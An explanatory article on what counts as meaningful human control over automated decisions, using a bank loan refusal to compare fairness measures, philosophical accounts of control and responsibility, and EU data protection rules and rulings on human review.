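# Human control over AI decisions: what counts as control, and whether oversight makes decisions seem fairer

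## Automated decisions, human reviewers and two meanings of fairness

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make all or part of a decision about a person. Banks use it to approve or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, and public authorities to assess benefit claims. The software may be a machine-learning model that estimates risk from thousands of past cases, or just a list of fixed rules. Many organisations that use such software keep a person in the process who checks, approves or can change the result, and they point to that person when asked whether the decision was fair.

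Whether a human reviewer makes a decision seem fairer to the person it concerns is a separate question from whether the reviewer makes it fairer. Researchers mostly use questionnaires to study how fair a decision seems. To learn whether it became fairer, someone has to look at who got what and whose cases were decided wrongly.

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data), defines human oversight as an arrangement in which at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. This excludes someone who watches but cannot change anything and, arguably, someone who could intervene but never looks. Oversight by a reviewer who is formally assigned but has no real influence on the result is called nominal oversight, or rubber-stamping.

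### One loan application, four arrangements

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a personal loan of £5,000. She states her income, debts and employment. Software compares her details with those of past customers and produces a score from 0 to 100, an estimate of how likely she is to repay. The bank's threshold is 60, and she scores 54. She is the decision subject. The bank employee who may or may not look at her file is the reviewer. The bank could divide the work between software and employee in four ways:

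- A person decides alone. The employee reads the file, perhaps talks to the applicant, and never sees a score.
- A person decides with a recommendation. The employee sees "54, decline" next to the file and then approves or refuses. Nothing happens until he acts. This is a hybrid procedure, and if he lends to her anyway, that is an override.
- Software decides unless a person steps in. The refusal goes out at midnight unless the employee stops it. If he is off sick, or has four hundred other files, it goes out.
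- Software decides alone. The refusal goes out and nobody at the bank has read the application.

The employee formally has far more control when the software makes a recommendation than when it sends a refusal by default, but the practical difference depends on how he works. If he accepts every recommendation, the applicant gets the same result as she would have from the software alone. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations. Where staff rely heavily on those recommendations, it advises organisations to treat the system as fully automated. Data protection law and philosophy have different tests for whether a person's part in a decision is large enough to count. Philosophers ask, for example, whether a system's behaviour responds to human reasons and can be traced back to someone who understood the system.

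### When the person acts

In the hybrid procedure, the employee sees the file before the bank sends any letter. The EDPS considers review at this stage the most consequential kind of oversight, because a person can still prevent the harm.

Review on appeal begins after the bank has refused the applicant and she has complained. By then she may have lost whatever she wanted the money for. The reviewer also misses some of the software's mistakes, because people it wrongly refused stay refused if they don't appeal, and people it wrongly approved have no reason to appeal. But an applicant who appeals can provide evidence missing from her file, such as proof that two missed payments were her previous bank's error. Her ability to challenge the decision and have the bank reconsider it is called contestability.

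People also shape the system itself. They chose which past customers the model would learn from, which facts it would count and where to set the threshold. If they had set it at 50 instead of 60, this applicant and many others would have got their loans, and still nobody would have read her file. Such choices can do more to make a bank's lending fair than any reviewer does, but they are not review, because no one has judged her case. An audit in which staff search a year of refusals for a pattern isn't review of her case either. It may change how the bank treats next year's applicants while leaving her refusal in place. A bank that speaks loosely of "human involvement" could mean any of these things.

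### Outcome fairness

Outcome fairness is the fairness of results. For a bank, it concerns who gets loans, who doesn't, and how mistakes are distributed among applicants. Computer scientists have proposed many formal definitions of it. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review of 39 empirical studies, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) cite an earlier survey that covered more than 20 definitions, and note that these often cannot all be satisfied at once.

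Demographic parity and equalized odds are two of the best-known definitions of fairness. For a bank deciding on loans, demographic parity requires approving the same share of applicants in each group. Equalized odds requires the bank's error rates to be the same in each group. This means the bank must approve the same share of each group's applicants who would repay, and the same share of each group's applicants who would default.

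| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 720 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| Approvals among those who would default | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) |
| All approvals | 760 (76%) | 620 (62%) |

This software meets equalized odds but fails demographic parity, and the bank can't adjust it to meet both without making it useless. A group's overall approval rate is the approval rate for its repayers times their share of the group, plus the approval rate for its defaulters times their share. For group A that is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the two groups have different shares of repayers, but the approval rate for repayers is the same in both groups and so is the rate for defaulters, the overall rates can match only if the bank approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as a lottery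 would.

So anyone who claims that a reviewer makes lending fairer needs to say which measure of fairness they mean. A bank also seldom finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so the cells for refused applicants in such a table are partly guesswork. Other criteria define fairness as treating similar individuals similarly. Reviewers can unintentionally make decisions less fair in this sense if one employee approves a file that a colleague would refuse.

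### Perceived fairness and its four dimensions

Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a decision or procedure to be, whatever its measured effects. Most of the concepts come from organisational psychology, where researchers spent decades asking employees about pay, promotions and bosses. *Organizational Justice* (Colquitt, 2012) reports from hundreds of these studies that people distinguish between liking a result and finding it fair. The chapter also traces how the field arrived at four dimensions of fairness.

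Distributive fairness, the oldest kind, concerns the result. J. Stacy Adams proposed in 1965 that people compare the ratio of what they get to what they put in with someone else's ratio. The loan applicant does this when she learns that a colleague with the same salary and debts got the money. People can also judge a result by need or equality instead. Her judgment is still a perception, based on one colleague's result, whereas the bank has the results for all applicants.

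Procedural fairness concerns the way the bank reached the decision. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied legal disputes in the 1970s, argued that people find a procedure fair when they can voice their concerns and so try to influence the result. Gerald Leventhal broadened this in 1980 into six rules, which Vosen (2021), in *Social Media Screening and Procedural Justice*, used to assess employers who search job applicants' social media. For a loan they come to roughly this:

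- Consistency: the bank treats applicants alike, and treats them the same way in March as in June.
- Bias suppression: neither prejudice nor self-interest steers the decision.
- Accuracy: the income on file is her actual income.
- Correctability: she can get a wrong decision changed.
- Representativeness: the procedure takes account of the concerns of the people it affects.
- Ethicality: the procedure respects ordinary moral standards, for example about privacy.

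Vosen adds voice as a seventh, since a person's interests can be considered without that person getting to speak. Software and people have different strengths on this list. A program applies the same threshold every time, while an employee can listen to an explanation. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment in which German and American participants rated algorithms as more consistent and human decision-makers as more personable.

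Robert Bies and Joseph Moag observed in 1986 that people also judge how the decision-maker treats them. Jerald Greenberg later split this into the remaining two dimensions, informational and interpersonal fairness. Informational fairness concerns whether the bank gives honest and thorough reasons, and interpersonal fairness concerns politeness and respect. Researchers on algorithms do not always use "interpersonal fairness" this way. Starke and colleagues count a system as interpersonally fair if it respects privacy and does not use protected data, which has little to do with manners. Two studies that both report "interpersonal fairness" may therefore have measured different things.

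The four dimensions are also correlated. Colquitt's chapter reports that, on the scales he developed, the correlation between distributive and procedural ratings tends to be in the .50s, and between procedural and informational ratings in the .60s (at 1, the ratings would rise and fall in lockstep). An applicant who thinks well of the procedure will probably think better of the result too. Vosen makes the same point about hiring, that rejected candidates may accept the decision more readily if they consider the procedure fair, even when they believe they were qualified. A bank has obvious reasons to want this effect, and would want it just as much if its refusals were wrong.

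### How researchers measure it

*Adding the "In" to Justice* (Colquitt, Long and colleagues, 2015) measures procedural fairness by asking employees questions such as "Are those procedures free of bias?", which they answer on a five-point scale from "to a very small extent" to "to a very large extent". Other items cover whether employees can express their views and whether they can appeal. Older questionnaires covered only how far a boss followed the rules of justice. Colquitt and colleagues added items about breaking those rules, such as whether decisions are "set in stone", and found that the longer version explained more of the variation in employees' reactions.

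These items were written about bosses and need some adapting for software. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, gave people in the UK short stories about automated decisions, including loan refusals, and asked how far they agreed with statements such as "The decision-making process was fair". In early trials, participants tended to use the fairness statements to say whether they agreed with the decision, so the researchers put a separate statement about agreement first. They also dropped the items on how the decision-maker treats people. Participants found it hard to say whether an imaginary applicant had been able to express views and feelings to a computer.

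That omission matters because a large part of what a human reviewer might add is the chance to be heard and treated with respect. The subject came up anyway when Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 participants in their laboratory. One complained that with an automated system there is "no sense of negotiation".

Of the 39 studies in the review by Starke and colleagues, seven measured perceived fairness with a single question and 16 adapted scales made for human decision-makers. None had a validated scale for decisions by algorithms. A half-point difference between two experimental conditions can still be meaningful, since participants in both answer the same questions, but comparing scores across studies is much riskier.

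### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people to miss problems that a system fails to flag and to act on the system's wrong advice. The bank employee would show automation bias if he refused the applicant at 54 even though a payslip in the file proved that the software had misread her income.

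Algorithm aversion is the opposite error. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes it as distrust that persists despite evidence that the algorithm performs better, leading reviewers to reject correct predictions.

People affected by AI decisions can be averse to AI too, though the average effect is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average consumer aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation, with large differences between contexts. According to MIT Sloan, another meta-analysis, covering more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't need personal treatment. Loan applicants may differ on whether their case needs such treatment. One with a steady salary may see the decision as arithmetic,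 while one with a divorce and a gap in her employment may want her circumstances considered.

### How the two answers come apart

The applicant judges the procedure by what reaches her, which is a letter and perhaps a phone call. Suppose the letter says that a member of the lending team has reviewed her application, but the employee simply clicked "confirm" on her file and on every other file that day. Applicants may well rate this procedure as fairer than a purely automatic one, and experiments can settle whether they do. The figures in the table would be the same under both procedures, because the employee changed no decisions.

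Now suppose the reviewer does read the refusals carefully, but understands the circumstances of people in group A better. The software refused 80 people in group A who would have repaid, and he approves 40 of them. It refused 60 such people in group B, and he approves 6. Wrongful refusals fall from 140 to 94, and both groups gain. But the approval rate among those who would repay is now 95% in group A and 91% in group B, up from 90% in both. By equalized odds, his conscientious review has made the lending less fair. Someone who cares mainly about the number of people wrongly refused would call it an improvement. Nobody could reach either judgment by reading the letter.

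Decisions can also become fairer without seeming fairer. An employee might catch misread payslips equally well for both groups while the bank keeps sending computer-generated letters that don't mention a human reviewer. The results improve, but applicants still believe a machine turned them down. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that systems can fail in this way, meeting a formal criterion while the people affected consider them unjust and don't trust them. Their argument is theoretical so far, but the bank would soon see the problem in the complaints it receives.

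## Philosophical accounts of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, began publishing papers on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. According to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), the group wanted international law to require meaningful human control over each attack. It argued that letting a machine apply force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising meaningful control.

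Many governments liked the phrase "meaningful human control", partly because it committed them to neither a ban nor a definition of "autonomy". Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that states agree only that people must remain responsible for lethal decisions. One attempt to specify what the phrase requires, by Roff and Moyes, appears in Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*. It calls for predictable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for the user, time to intervene and mechanisms for accountability.

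Most items on that list are not specific to weapons. For example, a bank employee with four hundred files to check also lacks time to intervene. Researchers have since applied the idea of meaningful human control to self-driving cars, surgical robots and software that recommends whom to hire.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody had the knowledge and control that responsibility normally requires. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a case devised by Baum and colleagues. Herbert, who runs hiring at a company, rejects an applicant named April because accredited software recommends rejecting her. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it isn't, and he can't see how it reached its recommendation.

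Kozlovski considers three senses in which Herbert might be responsible. Herbert is not accountable, in the sense of deserving blame, because he didn't know he was discriminating. He is not answerable, because the only explanation he can give April is that the software advised against her. Nor is the decision attributable to him, because it expressed values he doesn't hold. So although a person made the decision, April cannot hold him responsible for the discrimination.

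The company can't fix this by naming Herbert as the responsible person. Abbink and colleagues explain that the law requires control to be established independently, so a court may not declare that someone was in control just because holding them liable would be convenient.

Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist. In Herbert's case they could point to whoever accredited the software, or whoever bought it without testing it on applicants like April. But that reply works only if one of those people knew enough, or should have, and an account of meaningful control has to specify how much knowledge is enough.

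### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, took their answer from a theory about people. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had asked in 1998 when someone is morally responsible for an action. They were compatibilists, meaning they thought people can be responsible even if everything they do has prior causes. What matters on their view is the kind of process that produced the action. A person has what they call guidance control if the process meets two conditions:

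- It is moderately responsive to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street may recognise the reason to help and be unable to leave the house.
- It is the person's own. She sees that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method and can't blame the coin. Someone who has been brainwashed hasn't chosen the process behind her actions at all.

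Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account from a single mind to people acting through machines. When a bank refuses a loan, the process that produces the decision includes the software, the staff and the rules they work under. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions as necessary for meaningful human control, but don't claim that the two together are sufficient.

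### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very reliably, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

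For the loan, let P be the statement "this applicant can afford the repayments". The software tracks P if two conditionals hold:

- If P were true, the software would rate her as able to repay.
- If P were false, it would not.

Both have to hold across varied circumstances, including ones rare in the bank's records. Software that relies on postcodes might judge last year's customers well but misjudge a nurse who has just moved to a poor district. People have to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose, since the account doesn't require perfection.

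The system must respond to people's moral reasons for acting on the facts, as well as to the facts themselves. If the bank concludes that payments missed during a serious illness shouldn't count against anyone, the system's refusals ought to change. If they stay the same because the model learned its weights from older decisions, the bank's reasons no longer control its lending.

### Tracing

Under the tracing condition, a system's conduct must lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That same person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that people may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

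A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink knowing he would drive. With software, responsibility can also trace back to someone else, such as the manager who installed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible.

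A bank can meet either condition without the other. Suppose it buys its software from a contractor, and an outside auditor confirms that the scores respond to income, debts and corrected errors as they should. The contractor's engineers know the software's limits but consider lending the bank's responsibility. The head of lending accepts responsibility for the refusals, but nobody has taught her what the software can and can't do. This system meets the tracking condition but not the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split in the military, between programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use and commanders who feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

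Now suppose the head of lending is well trained, accepts responsibility and gets test results every month. She hasn't read this month's results, which show that since the last update the software has treated parental leave as unemployment and refused parents who could easily repay. The system fails the tracking condition because nobody at the bank wants these refusals. But it meets the tracing condition because she was in a position to know about them, so she is answerable for them.

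If she had ordered the software to turn parents away, it would have tracked her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad ends. In their example, a commander seeking an advantage knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to her reasons, and she is culpable for them.

### Control without approving each case

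In the debate over autonomous weapons, some scholars insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that a controller need not be close to the event in time or space. But they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough for these procedures to give them enough control.

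By the same reasoning, a loan refusal that nobody reads before it goes out could be under meaningful human control, but the software would have to respond to the right reasons, and somebody would have to understand it and answer for it. The bank can make this easier by limiting which cases the software handles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists. A bank could similarly send every self-employed applicant to a person if its software can't assess them well.

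An employee who approves every file may control very little. He may lack the information to question a score and have no say over the earlier choices that produced it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a manager who has formal authority over the final hiring decision but merely signs off on the software's recommendations.

On this account, having a person approve every decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Control also doesn't guarantee fairness, since a bank that deliberately refused one ethnic group could satisfy both conditions. Control gives a wrongly refused applicant someone who is properly responsible, which is worth having but doesn't make the decision correct.

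### Requirements for the system

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build to directly, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties that a system of people and software should have. They applied these properties to self-driving cars and to hiring software that scores video interviews. The last column of the table applies them to the loan.

| Property | What it requires | At the bank |
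|---|---|---|
| A moral operational design domain | Explicit limits on where the system can work and where it ought to, which the software respects | The software handles small loans to salaried applicants and ignores health data |
| Compatible representations | People and software share a workable picture of the task and of each other's limits | The employee knows that "54" estimates repayment and says nothing about honesty |
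| Ability and authority | People can act on the responsibility they carry | The employee may reverse a refusal and has the training and time to do it |
| Explicit links to responsible people | Someone can connect each outcome to human decisions, made by people aware of their responsibility | The bank records who set the threshold at 60, and that person knew whom it would exclude |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a system that entirely lacks any of these four properties is not under meaningful human control, though having all four doesn't guarantee it. Each property is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

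Under the third property, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. This ordering helps identify scapegoats. A bank breaks the first half of the rule if it blames an employee for refusals he wasn't allowed to change. It breaks the second half if he was allowed to change them but had only forty seconds for each file.

### Requirements for the reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead of the system. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what someone needs in order to do that. They use "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. A reviewer is effective, on their definition, if and only if he meets four conditions:

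- Causal power: he can change the system or its effects. An override button doesn't give him this if the back office ignores what he enters. Sterz and colleagues call that a pseudo-option. An option that is real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, does count.
- Epistemic access: he knows enough about the case, the software and the available remedies to see when to step in and how. He doesn't need perfect knowledge.
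- Self-control: he can choose a course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: he wants to do the job properly, giving suitable weight to everyone's interests.

On one account, a reviewer is effective if they meet the three conditions for moral responsibility and have fitting intentions. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a simulated drone crash, gives some evidence of how overseers see their own position. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings are about feelings of responsibility and don't show which group would have prevented more crashes.

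The two accounts disagree about whether the overseer's intentions matter. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. They call his oversight ineffective, even though he has power, knowledge and self-control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that bad aims don't remove control. A reviewer's intentions matter a great deal if the purpose of having one is to make decisions fairer, but hardly matter if it is to know whom to blame.

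Ordinary incentives can also undermine an overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager whose duty to prevent unfairness conflicts with the duty to invite only the strongest candidates. A loan officer who earns a bonus for low default rates would be in a similar position. Even accountability can make oversight worse, since a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad recommendation stand because he can't think how to justify rejecting it.

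### Which reasons, and whose

The tracking condition says that a system should respond to human reasons, but "reason" is ambiguous. Herman Veluwenkamp, whose argument Kozlovski takes up, distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Suppose a loan officer refuses people with foreign degrees because he falsely believes they default more often. He has a motivating reason for refusing them but no normative one. Software that tracked his motivating reasons would consistently repeat his mistake.

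Veluwenkamp concludes that systems should track normative reasons. This fits the theory's origins, since an addict has plenty of motivating reasons but fails to respond to the good reasons for stopping. But it creates a problem for using tracking to identify who is responsible. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, reasons don't belong to anyone in particular. If relieving hardship is a reason for the bank to lend, it is equally a reason for the software's designer and the regulator, so knowing that the software responds to that reason doesn't show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp thinks the most plausible solution is to use the tracing condition alone to determine who is responsible.

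Kozlovski objects that a system that tracks only good reasons can be overbearing. For example, a gambling addict might tell his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. There are excellent reasons not to go, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. The same problem arises when a customer asks a lender for money for a foolishly expensive wedding and can comfortably repay the loan. One answer is to use the moral operational design domain to exclude some reasons, so that the lender's software assesses whether she can repay and leaves the decision about the wedding to her.

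That still doesn't settle whose reasons the software should serve when they conflict. The bank wants profit and few defaults. The applicant wants the money, and may also want the bank to consider her divorce, or not to judge her by what other people with her postcode did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave this open. They require only that the reasons be those of humans, who may be designers, users, legislators or others. The applicant neither designs nor operates the software, so a bank could read the condition as leaving her out.

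There are several replies to this worry. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules society has set, even if its driver interprets them differently. Equality and consumer law could likewise bring applicants' interests into lending decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues directly include the people affected by a decision. In their hiring example, the relevant reasons include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want both employers and applicants involved in setting the system's limits. On Veluwenkamp's reading, an applicant's ability to repay counts in her favour whether or not anyone at the bank cares about it.

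Kozlovski also examines a proposal by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio to rank reasons from proximal ones, such as a driver's wish to take the wheel, to distal ones, such as safety. The system acts on the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. So a car lets its owner drive but takes over if she fails to slow for an obstacle. At a bank, the rule against discrimination would override an employee's wish to clear tonight's queue. But somebody has to decide which distal reasons to include, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concede that reasonable people may disagree. These replies also leave open how much profit a bank should give up to hear one applicant's explanation.

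### When reasons don't settle the matter

Kozlovski's own criticism would apply even if everyone agreed on whose reasons count. Sometimes the reasons for two options don't make either one better, but the options aren't equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and thinks it is common, including in business lending.

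Suppose a bank can fund one more business, either a bakery with steady takings or a start-up that may fail or may employ twenty people. Software can score them 71 and 69, but comparing these scores requires a common unit for security and opportunity, which may not exist. If the reasons for funding each business don't favor one over the other, tracking those reasons can't determine which to fund.

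Tracing is also weakened. If the software's explanation for recommending the bakery is its steady takings, the reviewer knows a reason for the choice but not why it outweighed the start-up's twenty jobs, so she can't properly answer the start-up's founder. Kozlovski warns that she may also stop questioning recommendations because each one looks reasonable on its own.

Kozlovski considers several solutions but doesn't settle on one. Designers could pick one precise interpretation of a vague standard. People could commit themselves to one option and so create a new reason to choose it, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes. Or the software could decline to recommend anything in such cases, though this would make it much less useful if such cases are common.

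The objection is weaker against tracking than it first appears, because human lenders face the same choices and one could reasonably require only that software stay within the range the reasons allow. It does more to undermine the hope that an explanation will always let a reviewer justify the result. When the reasons don't settle the decision, someone has chosen a tie-breaker, and the applicant's complaint should be able to reach that person.

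### Control for what purpose

Others doubt that the phrase "meaningful human control" has a definite enough meaning. Kozlovski cites Robbins and Davidovic among those who find it vague or contested. The human might be the operator, the designer, the person affected or a government, and they might control one output, the data the model learned from, or whether anyone may use such software at all. A bank employee who can reverse a refusal, for example, has control in only one of these senses.

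Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people should say what the control is for before they design it. She distinguishes five purposes, and each would put a different person in a different place:

- Safety and precision. Whether to have a reviewer, and at what stage, depends only on which arrangement makes fewest mistakes. For some tasks that may mean no reviewer.
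- Responsibility and accountability. The organisation needs a clear assignment of responsibility, and the responsible person may sit far from the individual case.
- Morality and dignity. Some decisions may be wrong to leave to a machine even if it makes them accurately, which could require a person to take the final step.
- Democratic engagement and consent. The people affected need to understand the process well enough to accept or challenge it, so part of the control belongs to them.
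- Institutional stability. The benefit lies in the appearance of control, which gives the public a reason to trust the institution.

A bank could serve the last purpose with an employee who clicks "confirm" on every file, as long as customers don't find out what he does. Davidovic says that organisations with this purpose should recognise it, because it leads to a different design, but doesn't say that it is a good reason for having him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not count his clicking as meaningful control, and by the standard of Sterz and colleagues his oversight isn't effective. Yet a bank could truthfully say it has a "human in control" whether it employs him, the careful reviewer or the well-informed head of lending.

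## What laws and regulators count as human involvement

When a bank tells an applicant that a person was involved in refusing her loan, it is also making a legal claim. Under European data protection law, the rules for solely automated decisions don't apply if a person took a meaningful part in the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, distinguishes human review that takes a decision outside these rules from human review that the law requires.

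EU law treats human involvement as a threshold in one law and a duty in another. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), human involvement determines whether Article 22 applies to a decision. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system has a duty to design it so that people can oversee it. A bank can benefit from claiming that an employee's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it gets no similar benefit from performing the oversight duty in the AI Act.

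### Article 22 and its threshold

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

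Almost any process involves a person somewhere, but under guidelines that European regulators finished in 2018, that alone doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines: an organisation can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The bank's refusals are therefore still solely automated if an employee just clicks "confirm" on every file.

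The Dutch authority had explained the other parts of Article 22 in October 2024, after the minister responsible for taxation asked about software that selects tax returns for checking. Its answer, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), defines "decision" very broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. The main limit on what the article covers is the requirement of a significant effect. A decision meets this requirement if decisions of its type could affect people significantly, so the right also protects someone whose automated result was favourable.

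The authority also says that an official must step in after the software has reached its result and before that result affects the taxpayer. The official must know how the selection works and how it shapes the final decision in order to judge whether the software was right to select that taxpayer.

Sometimes software decides only whose case a person will look at. The authority thinks that an ordinary tax check doesn't normally affect anyone significantly, even though it takes up time and may uncover errors. But automatically storing the result of a risk selection, or sharing it for other purposes, would soon count as a significant effect without meaningful human intervention, and the government would need a specific law to permit it. A bank that sends only its doubtful applications to an employee should likewise ask what else happens to the people it labels doubtful.

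### When a lender relies on someone else's score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender turned someone down after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and argued that lenders made the decisions.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument and ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes this to cover a score that the bank almost always follows, so that in practice the score determines who gets credit. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the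 agency calculated the score.

Suppose the bank buys its score of 54 from an agency, and its employee refuses nearly everyone below 60. The employee signs each refusal, but under this ruling the agency has already taken an automated decision about the applicant. Because the lender's general practice matters under the ruling, reading one file carefully might not change that. But the court gave no percentage for "strongly". A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases is clearly at risk, while one that follows it in 80% has little guidance. A high rate of agreement could also mean that the score is good.

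### The Dutch authority's four pillars

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote its guidance because nobody had fully defined "meaningful". It published the final version on 23 July 2025, after the consultation. As Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises it, the guidance has four pillars:

- Human. Reviewers consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm doesn't use, and know enough about AI to do so.
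- Technology and design. The screen presents data in context and doesn't encourage automation bias.
- Process. Review comes at the right moment, the workload is manageable, and reviewers have genuine authority to override the system.
- Governance. The organisation documents its policy, trains its reviewers and monitors how the arrangement works, using measures such as the override rate.

The consultation draft gives examples of errors a human reviewer might catch. An algorithm may flag an unusually large sum as possible fraud when someone has misplaced a comma. It may draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. It may also mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, when the reviewer can see that he had a dentist's appointment that day. These corrections take little expertise, but the reviewer needs information that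 the algorithm lacked, or the freedom to get it. The authority warns that if the reviewer cannot exercise that judgment, the decision may still count as solely automated.

Reviewers can find it hard to defend their own judgment against a numerical score. In the draft's hiring example, an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but software has given the candidate's cover letter a 9 for leadership. The interviewer can't express an impression as precisely as a score, and may start to doubt it. Employers can also influence reviewers' judgment directly. The draft describes an intermediary that assesses insurance claims and tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favor too often. These staff might fail to protect policyholders even if they have plenty of time and information.

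The authority notes that people have biases an algorithm may lack, and that removing those biases is sometimes a reason to use an algorithm. It also warns organisations against focusing so much on the reviewer that they never ask whether the decision itself is unethical.

### Uber and Ola

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola challenged automated decisions in court in Amsterdam, and the appeal court ruled on 4 April 2023. In its advice to the tax minister, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens uses the rulings to show what a significant effect is. Some of the automated decisions affected how much work drivers got, and therefore their income. Others were serious accusations that could lead to a report to the regulator or the loss of a taxi licence. It also mattered that the decisions came one after another, each further affecting earnings.

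Uber argued that its staff had reviewed suspected fraud before it deactivated a driver. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over similar conduct. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

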